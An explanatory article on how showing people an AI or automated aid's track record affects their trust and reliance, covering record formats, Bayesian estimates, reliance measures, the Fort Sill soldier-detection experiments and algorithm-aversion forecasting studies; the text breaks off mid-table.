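# Performance Records and Trust in AI: How Showing People a System's Successes and Errors Changes Whether They Rely on It

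## What a track record can tell a user, and when reliance is right

A track record is the set of a person's or system's past results on a type of task, such as the tumours a scanning program found and missed last year or an analyst's last fifty forecasts and their outcomes. People use these records to decide whom or what to rely on. A patient may ask how many of a surgeon's operations went well, and a notice beside a chatbot may show the share of questions it answers correctly. The record can be presented as a percentage, a count, a list of successes and failures, or a chart. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have run experiments to find out when this information helps people match their use of a machine to what it can do.

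Misplaced reliance on machines is older than modern AI. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the problem to the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread and users sometimes accepted advice that was clearly wrong. People also rejected automation that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, collected cases of both mistakes. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

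### Capability, trust and reliance

Actual capability is how well a system performs the tasks its users give it, and perceived capability is how well a user believes it performs them. A track record is evidence of actual capability, but it changes what people do only by affecting their beliefs about the system. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people can doubt a system that deserves confidence or trust one that doesn't.

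Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, switching on the autopilot or handing over a decision. In their account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow, but they often don't. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study they describe, a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

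Overreliance means following a system when one's own judgement or another source would do better, and underreliance means rejecting it when following it would be the better choice. One much-studied form of underreliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a less accurate human, often after seeing the algorithm err.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual capability. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and high specificity if it attaches to the particular function, moment or situation in which the system does well or badly. They sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record supplies only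 performance information, and trust based on only one of the three kinds can be volatile.

### One record in four forms

Suppose a program predicts delivery times, and an estimate counts as correct if it falls within five minutes of the true time. Over 100 deliveries, 80 of its estimates are correct. A designer could show users this record in four ways.

| Form | What the user sees | Keeps | Loses |
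|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 80% correct | The rate | Number of trials, order, size of errors |
| Count | 80 correct out of 100 | The rate and the number of trials | Order, size of errors |
| Sequence | 100 ticks and crosses, with 70 ticks among the first 75 and 10 among the last 25 | The count and the order | Size of errors |
| Histogram | 50 estimates wrong by 0–2 minutes, 30 by 3–5, 12 by 6–15 and 8 by more than 15 | The spread of errors and, if the bars show counts, the number of trials | Order |

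A performance histogram is a chart that shows how often each outcome, score or size of error occurred in a track record. If the record contained only right and wrong marks, the chart would have two bars and add nothing to the count. With sizes of error, it shows that eight deliveries missed the estimate badly, which matters to anyone who can accept a small delay but not a large one. The spread of errors can also affect which forecaster people choose. The sequence of results shows that the program was right 93% of the time at first and 40% of the time at the end, so a user who knows only the overall 80% will expect far too much of it tomorrow.

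The order of successes and errors also affects people's trust when there is no trend to detect. Lee and See report that people continue to trust a system less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improves, and that they keep more trust in a system that starts well and declines. Two users who see the same 80 successes in different orders can therefore trust the system differently. Format may matter even when the content is the same. Lee and See cite research in which people judged risks differently when they read frequency counts and specific instances than when they read bare percentages. Designers face the same choice of format when they show a confidence score, which is a system's own estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right.

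Users may learn a system's track record from its stated accuracy, which is the share of answers they are told it gets right, or from its observed accuracy, which is the share they see it get right. To observe accuracy, users usually need outcome feedback, which is information about the right answer that they receive after making a decision.

None of the four forms shows the situations in which errors occurred. If the delivery program failed mainly in snow, a user would want to know that more than the overall rate. Lee and See advise designers to display past performance and show how it depends on the situation. They cite work in which teaching air traffic controllers how the reliability of decision aids varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate.

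### Short records and long ones

A percentage conceals how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose a user knows nothing about a system in advance and regards every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. After *s* successes in *n* trials, Bayes' rule gives each possible accuracy *p* a weight proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). The average of *p* under those weights, which is also the chance that the next answer is right, comes to

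(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For 8 successes in 10 trials, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. For 80 in 100, it is 81/102, or 0.79. Both records show 80% accuracy, but the shorter one leaves the estimate closer to its starting value of one half. The uncertainty differs much more than the estimates do. After 8 of 10, the user can be 95% sure only that the true accuracy lies between 0.48 and 0.94, while after 80 of 100 the range narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87. A perfect record of three answers gives an estimate of 4/5, within a percentage point of the estimate from 100 trials but based on far less evidence.

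The uniform prior is a choice, and it strongly influences the estimate when the record is short. If a user knows that comparable products usually get nine answers in ten right, and replaces the uniform prior with one equivalent to ten earlier trials with nine successes, then 8 of 10 gives an estimate of 0.85 and 80 of 100 gives 0.81. The formula also assumes that every answer has the same chance of being right. This doesn't hold for the delivery program, because its accuracy fell. Its full record gives 0.79, while the last 25 estimates alone give 11/27, or 0.41.

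### Following an aid that errs

To decide when to follow a system, users need to know their own accuracy as well as the system's. Suppose a user sorts photographs into two classes and gets 70% right, while an aid gets 80% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the user is equally likely to be wrong whether the aid is right or wrong. In 100 photographs, both are right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6. Only the aid is right in 24, and only the user is right in 14. They therefore disagree on 38 photographs, and the aid is right in 24 of those, or 63%.

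Following the aid in 63% of disagreements, to match its success rate, is a mistake unless the user can tell in which ones the aid is more likely to be right.

| What the user does in the 38 disagreements | Correct answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 70 |
| Follows it in 63% of them, chosen at random | 76 |
| Always follows it | 80 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 94 |

Each time the user overrules the aid at random, the chance of being right drops from 63% to 37%. A user who always follows the aid changes 14 right answers to wrong ones, but this is still the best rule for someone who knows only the two accuracies.

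The figure of 94 assumes that the user's errors and the aid's errors are independent. If the aid errs only on photographs that the user also gets wrong, they disagree 10 times, the aid is right every time, and the best possible score from choosing between their answers is 80. If they never err on the same photograph, they disagree 50 times, and always choosing the right answer would give a score of 100. The individual records are 70% and 80% in all three cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, identify this correlation of errors as a key factor in what people can gain from an AI's predictions. They prove that when the errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement in expected results. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's signal by itself,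 which benchmark scores reflect, from its value when combined with what the human already knows. A track record that covers only the aid is evidence only of the first kind of value.

The table also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) handles unequal stakes with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide whether a signal is present in noise. For someone who checks AI-written statements, the signal is an error. The checker should correct a statement when the evidence is at least β\* times as probable if the statement is false as if it is true, where

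β\* = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(value of leaving a true statement alone + cost of spoiling one) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)].

The track record supplies the ratio of true to false statements. If 80 statements in 100 are true, that ratio is 4, and when both kinds of mistake matter equally, the checker should intervene only if the evidence favours error by at least four to one. If catching errors matters four times as much as avoiding needless interventions, the threshold falls to 1. On this account, a checker relies too much on the AI when their threshold is too high for the stakes, so a level of checking that is reasonable for a party invitation can be reckless for a prescription.

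### Two ways to lose points

Many studies count each acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance and each rejection of a right one as underreliance. By that count, a user who always follows an aid that is right 80% of the time overrelies in 20 cases out of 100, even when no better rule is available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this practice leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI's help scored lower than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, yet the usual count attributed most of their losses to overreliance.

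Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers and knows how likely each is to be right in every recognisable kind of case. Overreliance is a reliance level above the ideal decision-maker's, and underreliance is a level below it.

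Suppose that 20 of the 38 disagreements concern sharp photographs, on which the aid is right 18 times, and 18 concern blurred ones, on which it is right 6 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on the sharp photographs and the user's own judgement on the blurred ones, and scores 56 + 18 + 12 = 86. Someone who always follows the aid scores 80, losing 6 answers by following it too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Someone who follows the aid in 20 disagreements, the ideal number, but picks them at random scores about 75. This person loses about 11 answers by failing to tell the aid's good answers from its bad ones, which the framework calls discrimination loss. When a person errs in both ways, the calculation adds a second ideal decision-maker, who must follow the aid exactly as often as the person does. The difference between the two ideal scores is the reliance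 loss, and the rest of the person's shortfall is discrimination loss.

An overall accuracy figure most directly addresses reliance loss, because it corrects a wrong belief about how often the aid is right. It doesn't directly help a user judge when to rely on the aid for sharp versus blurred photographs. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss can also come from a wrong estimate of the AI's chance of being right, or of one's own, so a user who is wrong about the aid's record on blurred photographs will score poorly on discrimination.

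Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and the original researchers had suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that this excess reliance reduced their performance very little, and that nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Reliance loss was about the same whether they saw a statement of the program's accuracy or a heatmap of suspicious words, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. This is surprising because the statement gave only a single overall figure. Guo and colleagues conjecture that it told people something about how the program's answers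 relate to the truth.

A larger body of data points to both kinds of loss. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. People disagreed with them in about a third of cases, and in those cases the AI was right more often than the person. Yet people adopted correct opposing advice only 34% of the time, and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. At those rates, the user in the photograph example would score about 75, worse than by always following the aid.

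The best way to improve people's decisions depends on the task. On the hotel reviews, the program was 87% accurate and people 51%, so people would have done much better by taking more of its advice. On a set of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so only getting much better at spotting the AI's mistakes could have made a large difference. Berger and colleagues favour a procedure that doesn't require people to judge the AI's advice. The person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases.

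### How experiments measure reliance

In most experiments, participants give an answer, see the AI's answer and can then revise their own. The switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI's. It can mislead, because people can give the same answer as an aid they ignore. The user in the photograph example would match the aid 62 times in 100 without looking at it. For numerical judgements, researchers calculate the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of one half.

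Delegation is a different measure of reliance, because the user hands over a task before seeing the answers. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where users judge case by case how far to use a system, with autonomous driving, where they must accept or refuse it as a whole. An overall track record suits delegation better than case-by-case decisions, since a user who delegates cannot choose which answers to accept.

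None of these measures shows whether people were right to rely on the AI, so newer studies, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), use two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's correct answer after first answering incorrectly. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI's advice is incorrect. Berger and colleagues' figures of 34% and 80% are rates of this kind.

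Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of it. Ten used the older count of accepted errors and rejected successes, ten used the pair of relative rates, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The choice of measure affects the results. If a person and an AI give the same wrong answer and the person sticks to it, the older count includes the case as overreliance, while the relative rates exclude it because the advice changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 studies tested people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI, so their figures may not apply to professionals using real tools.

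*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that outcome measures also cannot separate people who think the advice through from people who comply blindly, since both may submit the same answers. Reliance is even harder to measure in open-ended work, which offers no single answer to accept or reject. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of such work people pass to an AI. Higher scores correlated weakly with poorer recall of the system in question (−0.145), and some users combined heavy reliance with good recall. The paper concludes that heavy reliance is often still appropriate for people who use the tool to learn.

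### Whether studies keep trust and reliance apart

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI. Researchers who display an accuracy figure and report a rise in "trust" may therefore have found only that users follow the AI more often. The study of user feedback mentioned above instead measures trust indirectly, through people's estimates of the system's accuracy.

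*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, argues for measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing users' choices. Both need measuring because they can differ. Mehrotra and colleagues recount a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved the calibration of users' confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Measuring only confidence would have made the information look like a success. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from asking the experts.

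Everett and colleagues accept the distinction between trust and perceived capability but doubt that the two can be fully separated. Trust questionnaires routinely include questions about whether a system is reliable, which measure perceived capability, and much of what people mean by trust may be an expectation that the system will perform well. Everett and colleagues ask researchers to state which meaning they measured. This small step would remove most of the confusion that Benk and Sokol complain about.

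Benk and Sokol's second objection is that the benchmark of Guo and colleagues works only for problems whose goals, options and correct answers are already settled. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but a storm breaks, the path offers no shelter, and the hiker slips and injures their head. Nobody can say whether the hiker relied on the AI appropriately without first deciding what the choice was supposed to achieve. The objection is weaker where a track record exists, since someone must have settled what counts as a correct answer in order to compile it. But it still applies when people use a record of one thing to decide about another. A record of finding the shorter path 99 times in 100 would be poor evidence about which path is safe.

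## Soldier-detection experiments in which people learned their own and their aid's error counts

Around 2000, psychologists working with the US Army Research Laboratory tested how an aid's track record affects whether people rely on it. Students and an aid did the same task, and the researchers told the students how many errors each had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine their reward. Most students who learned that the aid had done better still chose their own answers.

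### The task and the choice

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the photographs contained one soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well camouflaged. After each photograph, students answered whether a soldier was present and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer of their aid, a "contrast detector" that they believed scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. Some students instead had a human aid, a previous participant whose answers they saw.

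After the last photograph, the researchers told some students how many errors they and their aid had made. Every student then decided whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, which paid 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, write that the ten trials in the 2002 version came from the 200 already completed.

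That detail makes the error counts unusually good evidence for choosing between the student's answers and the aid's. Suppose a student made 40 errors and the aid made 20. Ten trials drawn from those 200 would contain, on average, eight correct answers by the student, worth $4.00, and nine by the aid, worth $4.50. The student didn't have to predict how the aid would do on new photographs, and choosing the aid involved no extra work. To earn more on average, the student only had to choose whichever had made fewer errors, although the difference in this example is only 50 cents.

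Among students who learned that the aid had performed far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also report a 1999 study by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck in which 67% of students ignored an automated aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. The researchers call this underreliance "disuse" and call overreliance "misuse".

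In a 2000 follow-up with the same procedure, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students were less likely to refuse the aid when they received feedback on its superior performance, whether after each trial, at the end or both. In the two studies above, however, a clear majority refused the aid despite the feedback.

### High expectations of machines

The students who refused the aid had not started with a low opinion of automation. In one of the 1999 studies, the researchers told half the students that their aid was the contrast detector and half that it was a previous participant, and warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. They then asked the students to estimate how many errors it would make in the coming 200 trials. Students expected about 14 errors from the program and 46 from the person, or accuracies of 93% and 77%. Random guessing would produce about 100 errors.

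*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) compared students' opinions of the aids with their choices. Nearly 275 students each took part in one of three experiments. In self-reports, they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to disuse an automated aid. They tended to rely on themselves whichever kind of aid they had.

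To explain the contradiction, the 2002 paper proposed that people judge machines through a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that machines perform almost without error. Because people expect other people to make mistakes, an error by a human aid is unremarkable, but an error by a machine conflicts with the schema, so people notice it, remember it and lower their opinion of the machine sharply.

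The students' estimates show how the same error count could lower one student's opinion of an aid and raise another's. An aid that made 20 errors in 200 trials, and so was right 90% of the time, would disappoint a student who expected 14 errors from a program but impress one who expected 46 from a person.

Students' ratings of their aids fit only part of this account. Du and colleagues report that students in the 2002 study rated their aid's performance more favourably if they had learned its total number of errors. Students without the total had evidently formed too low an opinion of the aid while watching it work, as one would expect if errors are more memorable than successes. But learning the total improved ratings of both human and automated aids, so the cause cannot be only a belief about machines. Another possible cause is that students often couldn't tell whether they or the aid was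 wrong. A student who missed a well-hidden soldier and then saw the aid answer "present" might easily have counted that answer as the aid's mistake.

The reasons students gave for their choices offer some indirect support for the schema. In one of the 1999 experiments, 44% of those with a human aid said they felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. One student wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". If that feeling had been the main cause of disuse, students would have rejected human aids more often than automated ones. The 2002 paper found that they rejected automated aids more often, so something else must have put them off the machines.

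Still, the researchers inferred the schema from a mismatch between what students reported and what they did. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has produced contradictory evidence about it. The schema is closely related to algorithm aversion, which later researchers studied by letting people watch forecasting algorithms make mistakes.

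### Seeing the aid's answer first

A second study with the Fort Sill photographs seemed to find the opposite problem. This time students saw the contrast detector's answer before they gave their own. The researchers assigned each student an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the students knew the figure. The students could take as long as they wanted, and the researchers told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious errors.

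Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the students' error rate when the aid was wrong (.27) and disuse as their error rate when the aid was right (.13). The misuse rate was higher whether the aid was accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers concluded that misuse was the larger problem.

The researchers calculated these rates with signal detection theory, as one minus the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, rather than as the share of answers that were wrong. A rate of .27 means that in 27% of pairs of one photograph with a soldier and one without, both from trials on which the aid was wrong, the student would have judged the empty photograph more likely to contain a soldier.

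The comparison also depends on how often the aid is wrong. The following table treats the two rates as ordinary shares of wrong answers and assumes they were the same for all three aids. Neither assumption is exact, so the table only roughly estimates where the errors in 200 trials would have come from.

| Aid's accuracy | Student errors after wrong advice | Student errors after right advice | Student's accuracy |
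|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 81.4% |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 83.5% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 85.6% |

With the 90% aid, more than four-fifths of the student's errors come after right advice, because the aid is rarely wrong. A student who always followed this aid would make 20 errors instead of about 29, so the student in the table relies on it too little by the standard of Guo and colleagues. Always following the 60% aid would produce 80 errors, and the student does far better by using their own judgement. A higher error rate after wrong advice therefore doesn't show that people rely on an aid too much. It would arise if students gave the advice any weight at all, or if the aid tended to err on the photographs that students found difficult.

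More worryingly, students did not rely more on the accurate aids than on the inaccurate ones, even though they had been told how accurate their aid was. Students with well-calibrated trust would have followed a 90% accurate aid far more often than a 60% accurate one. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that timing may explain this, because students learned the aid's reliability early on and were not reminded of it. Continual feedback, for instance after every trial, might have had more effect.

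Research on monitoring tasks makes this explanation plausible. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that handled a third. When the system's reliability was constant, people relied on it too much, whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. When its reliability alternated between those levels every ten minutes, they monitored it appropriately. They may have noticed a change in performance more readily than a steady level, even a poor one.

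Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two soldier studies to automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's term for using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking carefully. Users who see the aid's answer before giving their own can adopt it outright or give it too much weight, which is impossible if they have already answered. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) observed the same tendency in pilots planning a route during a flight. Pilots who received a poor plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none.

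The order of answers is a reasonable explanation, but Dzindolet and colleagues call their evidence for it indirect. The two studies also differed in other ways. One measured reliance photograph by photograph, and its students knew the aid's accuracy as they worked. The other measured reliance through one decision about ten trials, and students who received feedback learned the aid's error counts and their own at the end. In that final choice, a student who had learned that the aid was better could err only by refusing it, so overreliance was impossible. A study that changed only the order of answers would be a much better test.

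The same person could also show both results. Someone may be swayed by a machine's suggestion while examining a photograph but still refuse to let the machine answer for them when asked directly. An error count shown at the end could not correct either habit during the task.

### Misjudging the better source, and refusing it anyway

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing its perceived reliability with their own, and they call the result the aid's perceived utility. On this account, raising an aid's reliability from 60% to 75% will not increase reliance on it among users who believe they are right 80% of the time. People tend to overestimate their own ability, and they may start with too high an opinion of the aid and then lower it too far. Showing users their own error count together with the aid's is a good idea because it can correct both misjudgments.

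Yet the students who knew both error counts had little room to misjudge whether they or the aid was more accurate. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three ways that decisions about using automation can go wrong. Operators may not recognise that they can choose between automated and manual control. They may recognise the choice but misjudge how well each option will serve them, which is an appraisal error. Or they may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result, which Beck and colleagues called an action error and, in later work, an intent error.

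A track record directly addresses only appraisal errors. If a student wrongly believes that the aid made 50 errors, the true figure of 20 gives them a reason to change their choice. Repeating the figure will not help if the student already knows it and wants to be paid for their own work.

In one of the 1999 experiments, 23% of students justified their disuse of the aid by writing that they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, which could reflect an appraisal error. Students' remarks about fairness and moral obligation fit an intent error better, since they would apply however good the aid was. Dzindolet and colleagues also suggest that relying on oneself gives people an illusion of control.

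In the condition where the aid and the student had made about the same number of errors, 71% of students gave another reason for choosing their own answers, correctly explaining that they would not earn more by choosing the aid. Their choice shows that people may prefer their own answers when no money is at stake, but not that they would give up money to use them. Only the students with a better aid could expect to earn less by relying on themselves.

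In another target-detection experiment, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), in *Automation Usage Decisions*, used feedback about performance to reduce appraisal errors and scenario training to reduce intent errors. With feedback alone, 55% of choices were cases of disuse, in which people refused the aid when it was the better option. Adding scenario training reduced this, but still left it at 29%. The reduction is strong evidence that ignorance of the record was not the only cause of disuse.

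The figures of 81%, 67% and 55% come from different experiments, so the differences between them do not measure how well each form of feedback works. In each case, many people rejected a better aid after receiving performance feedback.

Larger rewards might change this, though the 2001 framework is ambiguous about the direction. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their studies. But in the same report they argue that people put more effort into important tasks and so rely less on automation, which could make disuse a greater problem in combat than in the laboratory. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers recalled turning off their automated systems. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, because the students had only a few dollars of cafeteria coupons at stake.

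In three later experiments, reported in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), participants learned an algorithm's accuracy and received training and summary feedback that let them assess their own skill. Comparing the two encouraged them to rely on the algorithm selectively. This result is more encouraging than the choices at Fort Sill, and it suggests that people do not inevitably refuse a better aid after seeing its record.

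### Which errors the count includes

An error total combines missed soldiers with false alarms, and the balance between them can matter as much as the total. Du and colleagues distinguish three ways to report a detector's performance. The first is the overall rate, which is the share of all its answers that are right. The second is a pair of rates. The hit rate is the share of real threats that it detects, and the correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm. The third is predictive values, which give the chance that an alarm, or the absence of one, is correct.

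People easily confuse the hit rate with the predictive value of an alarm. In Du and colleagues' example, an airport scanner detects 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags, and one bag in 100 contains a threat. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16.

Only about one alarm in six signals a real threat, although the scanner is right about 95% of bags overall.

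About half the Fort Sill photographs contained a soldier, which hid this problem. An aid that detected 90% of soldiers and correctly rejected 90% of empty photographs would be right 90% of the time when it answered "present". If only one photograph in 100 contained a soldier, the same aid would be right just 8% of the time when it answered "present". Its overall accuracy would still be 90%, so a soldier who relied on that figure in the field would greatly overestimate how often a "present" answer was correct.

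Du and colleagues tested the three kinds of information with 60 participants, who steered a simulated swarm of drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. An imperfect detector helped them, but they had to switch away from the steering display to check its answers. Those who received the overall rate or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who received the hit and correct rejection rates. To work out how likely an alarm was to be correct from the hit and correct rejection rates, participants also needed to know how common threats were. The result favours giving people figures they can apply to their decision without further calculation.

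### Telling people why the aid errs

If people lose confidence in a machine because its errors surprise them, explaining the errors in advance might help. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues tested this in three further studies with the Fort Sill photographs (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003). Students considered the automated aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance.

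An explanation of how a program works can make its errors less strange. Someone who knows that the program searches for human-like contrasts can see how it might mistake a patch of shadow for a soldier, and has less reason to think the whole program is broken. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation adds information about process to the information about performance that students gather by watching.

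But Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not warrant them. A user who knows why a program mistakes shadows for soldiers still does not know how often it does so, and an accurate aid and a poor one could come with the same explanation. To use the aid well, a student would also need its error count and their own, or some way to recognise the photographs on which it was likely to fail.

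## Forecasting experiments in which people watch an algorithm make mistakes

The students who searched the Fort Sill photographs all saw their aid's answers before deciding whether to use it. Without a comparison group that knew nothing of the aid's record, those experiments couldn't show whether watching it err made students less willing to use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) included such a group in four of its five studies. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

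### Two forecasting tasks and a bet

In Studies 1, 2 and 4, participants in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of a series of real students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, classmates' respect and early career progress. In Studies 3a and 3b, people recruited online predicted where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers, using its population rank, its number of major airports and a few similar facts. In both tasks, a statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

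In every study except Study 2, the researchers divided participants at random among four conditions:

- The control group saw no forecasts before the bet.
- The human group made practice forecasts and learned the true outcome after each one.
- The model group saw the model's forecasts and the true outcomes.
- The model-and-human group made practice forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the true outcomes as well.

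Practice covered 15 students or 10 states. Participants received feedback one forecast at a time, so they had to form their own impression of the average size of the errors.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. In the student task, the choice applied to ten new forecasts, each of which paid $1 if it was within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, it applied to a single forecast, which paid $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and varied the payment rule. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a person who had taken part in Study 1, and they saw that person's practice forecasts instead of their own.

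The model outperformed participants in every condition. Participants' average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In Study 3b, the averages were $0.49 and $0.30.

### How watching the model changed the choice

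Study 3b was the largest of the five, with 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the researchers' data, confirms the published results for this study and reports how many people made each choice.

| Forecasts seen before the bet | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

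Overall, 57% of people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change people's choices.

The effect is in the same direction in the other studies, but its size varies widely. The table below converts the published test results into correlations between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation of 0.15 in Study 3b, for example, corresponds to a fall from 57% to 42%. The last column excludes people in the model-and-human condition who did not see the model beat the human during practice.

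| Study | Task | Alternative to the model | Everyone who saw both | Only those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | Oneself | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3a | Airlines | Oneself | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3b | Airlines | Oneself | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Students | Another person | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The last column is the most relevant to track records. Even people whose evidence favoured the model were less likely to choose it than people with no evidence about it. The difference is statistically significant in three studies but not in Study 3a (*p* = .11). The researchers disclose that they ran Study 3b because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. The effect in the airline task is modest but probably real.

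The effect may be smaller in Study 3b because the model's lead was larger and easier to see. In Study 1, the model was only slightly better, and 15 forecasts were often too few to show it. About a third of the people who saw both sets of forecasts did not see the model do better, compared with a tenth in Study 3b. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would choose a model they had watched if its lead were large enough. But the two tasks also differed in their participants and in the number of forecasts at stake, so the comparison doesn't show how large the lead must be.

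### What people believed after seeing the record

In Study 3b, seeing the model's forecasts and their own made people's expectations of both more accurate, though still much too high. People who had seen neither expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen both expected 16. The true figure was 6. For their own forecasts, the first group expected 17 exact ranks and the second expected 9, when the true figure was about 2.

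Their estimates of average error tell a different story.

| Study 3b | Model's average error, in ranks | Own average error, in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Actual error in the practice forecasts | 4.4 | 8.3 |

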